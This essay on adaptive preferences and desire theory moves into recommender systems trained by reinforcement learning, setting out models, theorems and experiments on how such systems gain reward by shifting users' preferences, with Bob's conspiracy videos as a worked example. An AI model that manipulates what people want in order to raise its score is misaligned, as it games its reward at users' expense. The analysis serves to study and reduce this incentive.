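Circumstances can shape what people want even when no salesman or hypnotist sets out to do so. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster examined adaptive preferences, which people form in response to limits on their options. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. On a desire theory, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes he no longer wants. Elster objected that the fox stopped wanting them only because they were out of reach, so the fox's indifference can't justify keeping them out of reach. He thought that deliberately deciding to want what one can get, unlike this unnoticed adjustment, was compatible with autonomy.

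The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum had a similar worry about people in severe deprivation. Someone who has always been poor may learn to want very little and to be grateful for small comforts. If we judge by satisfied desires, she may seem to be doing as well as someone rich. Nussbaum describes women in southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme taught them to see their situation differently.

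That programme created desires that were at first frustrated. If we count satisfied desires minus frustrated ones, it made the women worse off until the water arrived. Antifrustrationism also implies that, as far as their desire for clean water was concerned, getting it could at best return them to where they had started. Few people would accept either description as the whole truth about the programme. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that we should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, and not only by whether they have what they want. This explains why the programme was good, but it gives up the idea that a person's desires alone determine her good.

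A desire theorist who instead refused to count adaptive preferences would exclude too much, because sensible people adapt to limits all the time. A footballer who loses the use of his legs and comes to love chess has formed a new preference because he could no longer satisfy an old one, and winning at chess is surely good for him.

It would also exclude too much in cases that look more like oppression. Suppose Meera grew up in a place where women could not take jobs. She came to want only to run a household, and she now runs one well. If her preference counts for nothing, satisfying it does her no good. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good for her from another. Terlazzo relies on the idea of a transformative experience, which changes what a person cares about.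 Before Meera formed her preference, it might have been objectionable for her to come to want so little. Now that her life revolves around her household, satisfying the preference can still benefit her.

This allows a reformer to open careers to Meera's daughters without treating their mother's life as worthless. But it also makes what is good for Meera depend on when we ask, which Dietz counted against theories that ignore future desires. Someone who finds that too strange could say that satisfying the preference is good for her but acquiring it was bad for her, because a different upbringing would have given her a better life. That seems enough to justify the reform, but it requires a way to compare the two lives.

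Philosophers also disagree about whether adaptive preferences are a problem because people did not form them freely or because the preferences are bad for them. Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences*, warns that the first answer encourages outsiders to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. She prefers to rely on an idea of well-being that allows for cultural differences. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) likewise argues against replacing people's adapted attitudes with the ones they would have had under ideal conditions.

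### Four tests of a legitimate origin

Heathwood (2005) thinks the origin of a desire makes no difference in itself. *The Problem of Defective Desires* describes someone who watches infomercials late into the night and ends up wanting nothing more than a vacuum device that cuts hair. Such a purchase often does the buyer no good, because he no longer wants the device by the time it arrives. On Heathwood's theory, a desire is satisfied only if the person still has it when he gets what he wanted. Or he may have overspent and so frustrated other desires. But if he can afford the device and remains pleased with it, Heathwood says it has made him better off.

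Some would reply that the buyer doesn't really want it, much as Rosati said that hypnosis could make a person care about things that are alien to her. Heathwood answers that calling a desire inauthentic can only mean that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires. That can't be quite right, because if a hypnotist replaced nine-tenths of Joan's desires, her few remaining original desires might conflict with most of the new ones and would then count as inauthentic.

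Anyone who thinks origins matter therefore needs a better test. Four possible tests are whether anyone deceived the person, whether the desire would survive full information, whether she endorses having it, and whether she agreed beforehand to acquire it. We can try them on four people. Sam's school made him read novels when he was ten, and by sixteen he loved them. Oscar disliked olives but kept trying them until he liked them. Heathwood's buyer saw an honest demonstration of the haircutting device. Joan did not agree to the hypnosis, but the hypnotist told her nothing false and made her glad to have her new interest.

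| Test | Sam's novels | Oscar's olives | The haircutting device | Joan's book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Survives full information | Pass | Pass | Depends on the buyer | Probably pass |
| Endorsed by the person | Pass at sixteen | Pass | Depends on the buyer | Pass, once hypnotised |
| Agreed to beforehand | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The ban on deception fails because people can influence each other without making any claims. Tremblay and Tremblay explain that American regulators call an advertisement deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect her choice. Joan's hypnotist does not mislead her in this way. The ban also rules out some desires that seem good. If a host serves squid and says it is chicken, his guest may discover a love of squid that lasts long after she learns the truth. Steedman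 raises the puzzle of an advertisement that falsely says a product is in fashion, but is believed by enough people to make the claim true.

Full information is hard to define. As Steedman points out, nobody can completely describe any product, so someone has to decide which facts are relevant. Many tastes also require more than knowing facts. Oscar could have read everything there is to know about olives and still disliked them. If tasting olives counts as getting information about them, then informing Oscar is the very process that gave him the desire. Some ways of changing people would then pass the test and others would fail, with no explanation of the difference. And, as Dietz argued about ideal selves, a desire produced by hypnosis may pass the test anyway.

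Endorsement requires a higher-order desire, a desire about what desires to have. Steedman cites the philosopher Roger Crisp, who argues that many people strongly want others not to manipulate them without their knowledge and for no good reason. A person with that wish would probably disown a desire she traced to hypnosis. But a hypnotist who can make Joan want a book can presumably make her glad to want it too. The endorsement test would also count against some harmless desires, such as the wish for innocent pleasures in Heathwood's example of a severe upbringing.

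It also matters that Sam was glad only later that the school had insisted. At ten, he had no wish to become a reader. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, shows why later gladness is not a reliable sign that a choice was right. It seems sensible to stay in and work on a paper because you will be glad you did. But suppose that parents could cure their baby's deafness. If they don't, the child will grow up shaped by deafness and will probably be glad that they didn't. The same reasoning then seems to favour leaving the baby deaf, which many people doubt is a good argument. A person's gladness may show only that she has come to value the life she got.

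Requiring prior consent gives the expected answer about Joan, but it also rules out Sam's love of novels. A ten-year-old can hardly consent to a taste he can't yet imagine, and most people picked up their tastes from parents and friends without consenting to them. Consent is also a better test of whether someone has been wronged than of whether she has benefited. If Dorsey's athlete freely chose the pill that makes him content with shuffleboard, nobody would have wronged him, but anyone who thought his contentment a tragedy would still think so.

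Combining the tests doesn't help, because Sam at sixteen and Joan after her hypnosis get the same results on all four. Any rule that uses only those results must include both their desires or exclude both.

The tests do seem to miss a difference between Sam and Joan. Sam came to love novels because of what he found in them, and he might have found them dull, as some of his classmates probably did. Joan would have wanted whatever book the hypnotist named. Perhaps a desire has a legitimate origin if the person formed it by responding to the thing itself. This proposal is more promising, and it fits Perry's complaint about propagandists, but responding to the thing itself is a matter of degree. People come to like many foods and songs mainly because they keep encountering them, and the man who watched a haircutting device in use was responding in part to what it could do.

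One problem Dietz raises would remain even with a perfect test of a desire's origin. Joan still seems to benefit from owning the book once she wants it, so the test would have to apply to whether people should create a desire, not to whether satisfying it afterwards benefits anyone.

The other problem is that the test would still allow people to gain by acquiring more desires of the approved kind. Suppose a company never lies to or hypnotises anyone, and employs teachers as good as Sam's to interest people in thousands of inexpensive hobbies. Every desire it creates has a good origin. If satisfying such desires is good in itself for people, the company can keep creating value as long as its customers have time for another hobby.

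## When a learning system scores higher by changing what its user wants

Joan's hypnotist and the company with the good teachers both chose which desires to create. A recommender system can create desires that nobody chose, because its designers may have trained it only to get clicks.

Suppose engineers train a video app by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions, gets a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that brought the most reward. The reward is 1 if the user clicks on a suggested video and 0 if she doesn't. The engineers hope the app will get more clicks by learning what each user likes, but a suggestion can also change what she likes. Priya enjoys cooking videos and clicks on half of those the app suggests, so 100 suggestions bring 50 clicks. If the app suggests 100 true-crime videos instead, she ignores the first ten, but the titles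 make her curious. She is soon hooked and clicks on nine in ten of the rest, which brings 81 clicks.

A training method that gives early suggestions credit for later clicks will favour true crime, because suggesting it brings more clicks over time from users like Priya. Nobody has to program the app to account for her preferences or the fact that they can change.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the best way for a system to get clicks is to make users more predictable, because it can then keep showing them things they will click on. He also claimed that social media had already done this to people, which needs separate evidence. Predictability alone isn't enough, since a system gets no clicks from a user who predictably clicks on nothing. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues,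 2022) describes the incentive more broadly, saying that a system trained to do well over a long period gains by making preferences easier to satisfy. The problem also extends beyond videos. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* considers any software whose goals depend on what a user does, such as clicking, buying something or exercising.

### A model in which preferences can change

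The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has no separate component for the change in Priya. It consists of the possible situations, the actions open to the system, the probability of each action leading from one situation to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. If the model describes a situation only by what is on the screen, a true-crime video gets the same score before and after she is hooked.

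Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- S, the set of situations, or states, that the outside world can be in. The state at step t is sₜ.
- Θ, the set of "cognitive states" that the person can be in. Each one, θ, covers whatever affects how she evaluates the system's actions, including her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences.
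- A, the set of actions open to the system. Its action at step t is aₜ.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability that the world and the person will next be in states sₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁, given their present states and the system's action.
- R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ), the score that the person would give to step t if she were in cognitive state θ. There is one such reward function for every θ.

The last part lets us ask how a person with one set of preferences would score something that happens when she has different ones. For example, we can ask what Priya, when she liked cooking, would have thought of her later evenings of true crime.

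The model does not determine which of her preferences should score each step, so the designer has to choose. One choice is real-time reward, which scores each moment by the preferences she has at that moment. Write ξ for everything that happens over a run of H steps, numbered from 0 to H − 1. Its total is

U(ξ) = the sum, from t = 0 to t = H − 1, of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ).

The horizon H is the number of steps that count. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. Reinforcement learning on clicks comes close to maximising real-time reward, because each click depends on what the user wants when she sees the video.

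Carroll and colleagues argue that treating θ as one more feature of the situation, with a single reward function, hides the choice of which θ to score by but doesn't remove it. The most natural way to include θ this way is to score each step by the person's current θ, which is the same as real-time reward.

To say that a system influenced somebody, we also need to know how she would have changed without it. The model therefore includes a do-nothing policy, π₀. A policy influences her if it makes any difference to the probabilities of the paths her cognitive state might take. There is an influence incentive if this is true of every optimal policy π*:

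P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ at the last step | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ at the last step | π₀).

If even one optimal policy lets the user's wants develop as they would have anyway, there is no influence incentive by this definition. The definition applies whether the influence is good or bad. If the best policy for a language app makes its users fond of Italian films, the app has an influence incentive.

"Doing nothing" is harder to define for a real platform. Researchers have compared recommender systems with a feed that shows the newest posts first, with random recommendations and with no platform at all. These comparisons can give different answers about how much influence a system has.

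### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. The videos make him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. With his original preferences, Bob rates doing nothing at +10 and the videos at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates doing nothing at −100 and the videos at +100.

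| Step | Preferences Bob has at that step | His score for the videos | Total so far | Total if the system had done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | −100 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | New | +100 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | New | +100 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | New | +100 | 200 | 40 |

The original Bob scores the first showing of the videos, because he has not changed yet, and the new Bob scores every later one. Over H steps, always showing the videos earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and never showing them earns 10H. Always showing them therefore earns more when H is at least 3. For those values of H, no plan that mixes the two does better. Waiting a step earns 10 but gives up one of the later scores of 100, and stopping after Bob has changed loses 100.

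If Bob's original preferences were used to score all three steps, the videos would score −300 and doing nothing would score 30. If his new preferences were used instead, the videos would score 300 and doing nothing −300. No policy is best by both standards, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous. Real-time reward favours the videos because it uses his original preferences only for the first step.

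One could object that if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should take all the later videos into account and score the first one far below −100. But a score of −1,000 would only delay the result until the thirteenth step. To prevent it at every horizon, Bob would have to keep lowering his score as the horizon grew. The new Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

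A more basic problem is that the sum counts a point from the original Bob the same as a point from the new one. Anyone who doubts that we can compare satisfaction across such different outlooks will also doubt the total. The system's score still rises, because training adds the numbers whether or not the sum measures anything about Bob's welfare.

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she scores nudges at +100, and wants them even for times when she will be tired again. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would be happier about Diana, much as they think better of a music teacher than of a company that creates a craze. But the two cases have exactly the same states, actions, changes and scores,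 so a designer who wants the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone has to give it information that this model leaves out.

### When changing the person pays in the long run

A theorem in the same paper shows that the incentive doesn't depend on Bob's particular numbers. Suppose that nothing happens by chance and that a person can have only two sets of preferences, A at the start and B after a change. Suppose also that the system can reach a situation where one particular action turns A into B, and that B never turns back into A.

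Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns over an endless run starting in situation s with preferences θ. Call the initial situation s₀ and the situation just after the change z. In a model with finitely many situations and actions, suppose that some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, z, B) − max r̄(π′, s₀, A) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change the person, and ε is a positive number. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In other words, changing the person eventually pays if the changed person can bring a higher average reward than the unchanged one.

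In the proof, reaching the right situation and making the change takes a fixed number of steps, so the loss on those steps is fixed. After that, the policy that makes the change gains on any policy that leaves the person alone, in proportion to the number of steps. Only finitely many policies leave the person alone, so beyond some horizon, changing the person scores higher than all of them.

The theorem doesn't apply to Bob, because he changes back when the system does nothing. If one video changed him permanently, the two averages would be 100 and 10, and the theorem would apply.

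The necessary horizon may be extremely long. Suppose a system scores 10 points a step with a user's original preferences and 10.01 with her new ones, but −1,000 on the step when it changes them. Influence would then raise the total score only after about 101,000 steps. The theorem also gives no reason to expect influence when the new preferences are no more rewarding than the old ones.

### Why changing the horizon doesn't remove every incentive

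A simple remedy in Bob's case would be to count only one or two steps in training, since making him a conspiracy theorist then wouldn't raise the system's score. According to Carroll and colleagues, most recommender systems in use already chose each item for its immediate result, despite growing interest in reinforcement learning.

Their clickbait example shows why this isn't enough. A misleading headline gets a click today, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so she responds less in future. Suppose a trusting user brings the system 2 points for ordinary news and 3 for clickbait. Once disillusioned, she brings 0.5 for news and nothing for clickbait, and her trust never returns.

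A system that counts the reward from only one step will choose clickbait, which brings 3 points, over news, which brings 2. Over two steps, clickbait followed by news brings 3.5 points, news twice brings 4, and news followed by clickbait brings 5. The best plan for a fixed run of any length is therefore to show news until the last step and then show clickbait, when there is no later reward to lose. A system that makes a new two-step plan at every step will always show news, because each plan puts clickbait second and the system replans before it gets there.

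A longer horizon can therefore remove the reason to use clickbait, which was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But it can also give the system a reason to change Bob. With these numbers, a system that looked exactly two steps ahead would avoid both problems, but only by luck. If Bob had rated the first video −10, changing him would score 90 points over two steps, compared with 20 for not changing him. Every horizon would then give the system a reason either to use clickbait or to change Bob.

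The horizon also limits what a system can learn to do. If a kind of influence takes twenty steps, a system that trains on runs of ten can never complete it. This rules out both slow manipulation and slow teaching. Carroll and colleagues show that lengthening the horizon can either create or remove the incentive to influence. In their example, influence brings 1 point at every step. Without influence, the first step brings a small fraction of a point, and later steps alternate between 2 points and 0. Influence therefore scores higher at every odd horizon and lower at every even one. Real platforms are unlikely to behave like that, but the example shows that neither a shorter nor a longer horizon is always safer.

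It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube chose videos by predicting how long a user would keep watching during the whole session. Each choice looked like a decision about one video, but the prediction depended on what the user would watch afterwards. Suppose engineers repeatedly deploy such a system and retrain its predictions on how long people watch. Carroll and colleagues argue that each round improves the system's policy for choosing videos in the same way as a standard method of reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough, the process ends with the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session. Actual systems may fall well short of it, because real predictions are less accurate, user populations change, and platforms filter and reorder what a system recommends.

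### Tracing the incentive through a diagram

Before the dynamic-reward model, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) showed how to look for incentives without knowing any numerical values. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what directly affects what. One point in the diagram stands for the system's decision and another for the score it is supposed to maximise. In the paper's example, the system decides which posts to show a user, and its score is the number of clicks she makes. The posts affect her opinions, and both affect what she clicks on.

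They say there is an instrumental control incentive on something, such as her opinions, if the system could alter its score by that route. Let X stand for her opinions, U for the score, and X_d for the opinions she would have if the system made decision d. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, some decision d makes

E[U if X were X_d | what the system observes] ≠ E[U | what the system observes],

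where E means the expected value. In the example, we keep the post that the system would actually show but imagine the user with the opinions she would have had after seeing a different one. If that changes the number of clicks we should expect, there is an instrumental control incentive on her opinions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when arrows lead from the decision to X and from X to the score. The user's opinions after seeing the posts meet this condition, because the posts affect those opinions and the opinions affect her clicks. Her original opinions do not meet it, even if different ones would have brought more clicks, because no post can change what she thought before she saw it.

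Engineers could redesign the system by rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The system would then gain nothing by changing her opinions, though it would still gain by choosing posts she already likes. But if the separate model is trained on data from people whom earlier posts had already changed, the effects of that influence may enter the score again. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post alone.

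Diagrams of this kind show where an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is or whether it outweighs others. They also require the designer to know what causes what. An instrumental control incentive on someone's preferences doesn't always mean that the best policy changes them. In Bob's two-step case, doing nothing is best and earns 20. If Bob somehow had the new preferences at the second step even though the system did nothing, the system would earn 10 − 100 = −90. His preferences affect the score, so there is an instrumental control incentive on them, although the best policy leaves them unchanged. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, this is not an influence incentive.

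The two definitions can also differ in the other direction. If engineers reward a system only for behaving as randomly as possible, its random choices may happen to change what users like, and every optimal policy may have this effect. The system would then have an influence incentive, although no arrow leads from users' preferences to the score. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because influence that is only a side effect can still do harm. The redesigned recommender might likewise change somebody's opinions without raising its score.

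### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

A system may fail to exploit an incentive because of how its designers train it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in small experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is any change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. A news recommender can cause this shift by altering its readers' interests or by driving some readers away. If its score depends on predicting clicks accurately, either change may raise its score, as in Russell's argument about predictable users.

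In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. A training method reveals the incentive if a learner with enough capacity and practice would take up that behaviour more often than by chance, and hides it otherwise. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for example because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

One of their two tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the learner plays against its own previous move.

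| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the score by half a point now and adds an extra point next time, just as the first video shown to Bob lowers the score at once and raises it later. The experimenters set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates, because it is then exploiting an incentive that its training should have hidden.

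Simple learning algorithms almost always passed. Many learners failed when the experimenters added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. Learners that had been cooperating were in a better position when the method compared scores, so it copied them. The rewards had not changed, and each learner still aimed only at its current reward.

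In runs without copying, a standard algorithm called Q-learning also failed in three cases out of five, cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. The algorithm tended to repeat its last move, so it usually compared the table's payoff for cooperating after cooperating (0) with its payoff for defecting after defecting (−0.5). This made cooperation look better than it is for the present step.

In the other test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting zero for each is best on the current step, but a guess above 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict on the next step. Simple learners again passed, and those with population-based training often failed.

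Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site whose readers grew more interested in any topic that the recommender put at the top. Readers who liked the top article came back more often, and those who didn't came back less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of reader. Better prediction alone could have caused some of this, so the experimenters compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those with population-based training caused more change than the others above 60% accuracy, but less below it.

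To reduce these failures, the experimenters tried context swapping, which moves learners between separate copies of the environment so that a learner doesn't benefit later from its own actions. In both tests, failures fell to nearly the level of the simple algorithms, except in some small populations. Context swapping did not work well on the simulated news site.

These were small experiments with simulated readers who were programmed to change, so they give no evidence about how easily real people change. They do show that engineers can keep the same reward, adopt a more effective training method, and end up with a system that exploits changes in its users. Krueger and colleagues did not conclude that a system should try to keep people's preferences fixed. People also change their minds in response to good arguments, and a system with an incentive to preserve their preferences might interfere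 with that.

### Real-time reward and the proactive view

Real-time reward treats new preferences much as the proactive view treats new desires, since a system gains by giving a person a preference and then satisfying it. Bob's total rises, as Ruth's did when she became addicted to the drug, because many new satisfactions outweigh an objection to having them. Neither method of counting requires that the person wanted to change.

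Real-time reward and the proactive view can differ over preferences that a person has given up. The original Bob would score conspiracy videos at −100 even for times when he likes them, but real-time reward leaves out that score once he has changed. A proactive theorist, who accepts that new satisfied desires are good for people, could agree with leaving it out or could say that earlier wishes about one's later life still count.

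Real-time reward scores each action by the preferences a person has at that moment, and it can favour actions that she would never prefer. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person initially scores doing nothing at 5 and a push at 0. A push changes her preferences, so that she scores doing nothing at 25 and a push at 20. Doing nothing restores her original preferences. Both before and after the change, she prefers by 5 points that the system do nothing. But over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while two pushes followed by doing nothing earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so a system that maximises real-time reward will push her.

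A proactive theorist could accept this result if the extra 20 points meant that she now had stronger desires and was getting what she wanted. But perhaps she now just rates everything 20 points higher. In that case she has no new desire, and her existing desires are no better satisfied than before. The system has raised its score without benefiting her, even on the proactive view.

Clicks are an even poorer guide to whether people are getting what they want. In Heathwood's terms, a click is evidence mainly of a behavioural desire, not of genuine attraction. A man may open every story about a celebrity he despises and wish afterwards that he hadn't. Frustration can also bring clicks. Someone who opens twelve videos looking for one that explains how to fix her tap, and never finds it, adds twelve clicks to the system's score. If the system had shown her the right video first, she would have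 added only one. So even someone who accepts the proactive view has no reason to think that a system with more clicks has done its users more good.

The hypnotist meant Joan to want the book, and an advertiser means customers to want the product, but a recommender system need not intend to change a user's preferences, or even represent them. Training can favour a sequence of videos because of its effect on clicks, even if the designers don't know that the effect comes from a change in the user. This makes it harder to apply a test of how a desire arose, such as whether anyone deceived or manipulated the person, because the videos may all be honest and nobody may have planned the sequence. If something is wrong with the way Priya came to love true crime, it may be only that the app selected the videos by what they would lead her to click on, whether or not the change was good for her.

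An influence incentive depends on which policies score highest, so it exists whatever theory of value is true. The theories disagree about whether acting on it does the person any good. Suppose that Bob's scores measured how far his desires were satisfied. On a proactive theory that added them up, the videos would make him better off from the third step, leaving aside any effects on the rest of his life or on other people. An antifrustrationist would count only the negative scores, which come to −100 if the system always shows the videos and 0 if it never does, so on her view the videos would make him worse off at any horizon. Supporters of the two theories would disagree about whether engineers should train a system on the sum of all his scores, but they could agree on the calculation of what such a system would gain by changing him.

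## What is known about recommender systems changing what people want

Priya, Bob and their numbers are fictional. People who ask whether the same thing happens to real users often treat three different claims as one. The first is that recommendations change what people want. The second is that a system trained for long-term engagement will learn to change people when this raises its score. The third, and strongest, is that systems now in use have learned to do this.

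The claim about systems now in use implies the other two but does not follow from them. For example, a feed might change its users as a side effect of showing them whatever is popular, without raising its score. The claims also need different evidence. Researchers can test whether recommendations change people by randomly varying what people see and then measuring what they want. They can study what a system learns from training by comparing its choices with those it would have learned to make if its users could not change. But evidence of what a working platform's system has learned can come only from that platform.

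### What a changed click record shows

A change in what someone clicks on may reflect a change in what the app shows them rather than in what they want. Suppose that Priya clicks on fifty cooking videos and no true-crime videos in January, and on twenty cooking videos and sixty true-crime videos in June. The app may have shown her no true-crime videos in January and a hundred in June. If she would always have clicked on sixty in every hundred, her record would change in the same way even though her tastes had not.

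Dividing Priya's clicks by the number of videos the app showed her removes this problem, but a higher click rate still doesn't prove that her tastes have changed. If her click rate for true crime rises from 40% to 60%, she may have come to like the genre more. Or the app may have learned that she likes unsolved cases and is bored by trials, and changed which videos it shows her.

Changing only what people see can greatly change how much they engage. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. In the simulation, users can see a prominent account's posts only if they retweeted that account in the previous month. The switch lowered retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, although engagement rose in a third of the runs.

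A field experiment in China shows how hard it is to separate these explanations with real users. In spring 2022, a large short-video platform tried to persuade people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos telling viewers that it was late. For about a week, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, stopping the boost for each user after one reminder. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the users with the boost spent 14.75% more time on the app in those early hours and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

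Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content, learned from their response to the reminders, and kept adjusting their feeds after the boost ended. To check this, they split the number of videos people played into the number the system recommended and the share of those that people chose to play. The system recommended more videos about games and anime and fewer about books and cars. The categories that gained the most recommendations tended to be those that had appeared alongside celebrity content in earlier feeds. People also played a larger share of the recommended videos in almost every category, but these increases did not tend to be larger in the categories that had appeared alongside celebrity content.

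This is good evidence that the system changed its recommendations, but weaker evidence that the users stayed the same. People would play a larger share of the videos if the system got better at choosing them within each category, but also if they were getting into the habit of watching late at night. Nobody surveyed the users about what they wanted, but Luo and colleagues point out that people did not watch more live streams, which the recommender doesn't control, so they had probably not become more attached to the platform in general. The researchers also report that celebrity recommendations rose most among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of such content, as their explanation predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

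Even if this explanation is right, the system may have created some desires. Luo and colleagues say that it discovered "latent" preferences, which here means roughly what people would watch if the system showed it to them. Someone can have a latent preference for celebrity videos without wanting to see any, just as Heathwood had no desire for the unfamiliar food he would have loved. If she sees some and then wants more, the system has discovered her latent preference and also given her a new desire.

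### Recommendations and ratings

A simpler way to test whether recommendations affect people is to give everyone the same item and vary only the recommendation. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) used this method with television programmes and jokes. People's ratings moved towards the predicted rating they were shown, and moved further when the experimenters distorted the prediction more.

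Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, ran a similar test with music. Thirty people first rated a set of songs, then used three recommenders whose predictions were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. Before each ten-second excerpt, the recommender displayed a cue predicting that the listener would like or dislike it, and afterwards the listener rated it from 1 to 9. Compared with a "like" cue, a "dislike" cue lowered ratings by 0.78 points for songs that people already liked and by 0.55 points for songs they disliked.

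The listeners trusted the more accurate recommenders more, but it was less clear whether that trust affected their ratings. The main analysis found no effect. When Cheung and colleagues compared ratings of the same songs across recommenders, they found that "dislike" cues from the most accurate recommender lowered ratings by a quarter of a point more than those from the least accurate one. They found no such difference for "like" cues.

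The cues may have changed how much people liked the songs, or only how they rated them. A listener might enjoy a song less because a reliable system predicted that she would dislike it, or she might enjoy it just as much but rate it lower. The brain recordings provide only weak evidence about which happened. While the music played, activity in one frequency band differed between songs that people had earlier said they liked and disliked, but the researchers detected no effect of the cue on this activity. With only thirty listeners, they could easily have missed one. A better test would let people choose songs a week later without cues, because a recommendation that changed what they wanted should also change what they chose.

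### What happens when researchers change people's feeds

Social media systems influence people mostly by choosing what they see, and several research teams have randomly varied what users are shown. In summer 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered posts and added others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. About a quarter were already using the chronological feed. The table shows the effects of switching feeds, in percentage points, compared with users who stayed on their original feed.

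| Outcome | Switching to the algorithmic feed | Switching to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching to the algorithmic feed were statistically significant, and none of the effects of leaving it were. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction on a combined index of political attitudes. Neither joining nor leaving the algorithmic feed had a significant effect on which party people supported, how much more warmly they felt about their own party than the other, or how satisfied they were with life.

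Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following these accounts after leaving the algorithmic feed, which helps explain why leaving it had so little effect. Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed from the start, and people who had chosen the chronological feed were easier for the algorithm to influence.

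If the effects of a feed last, earlier experiments that changed people's feeds and found no effect on their attitudes are less reassuring. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. This changed the political content they saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Related experiments also found no effect on polarisation when they removed reshared posts or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. These results are evidence that changing a feed for a few months doesn't reverse any effects it has already had on people, but they don't show whether it affected them when they first joined.

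The experiment on X is the best evidence here that a recommender in use has changed people's attitudes. Some of those attitudes are close to desires, since someone who comes to rank immigration above other issues probably wants something different from the government than she did before. Other attitudes, such as the view that an investigation is unacceptable, are mainly judgements. The experiment did not measure whether people came to want different music, products or ways of spending an evening.

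A feed can also change people in ways its owner did not choose. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers for up to six months around the 2024 election. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives. Two promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans, and a fourth replaced them with posts that defied stereotypes about either party's supporters. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

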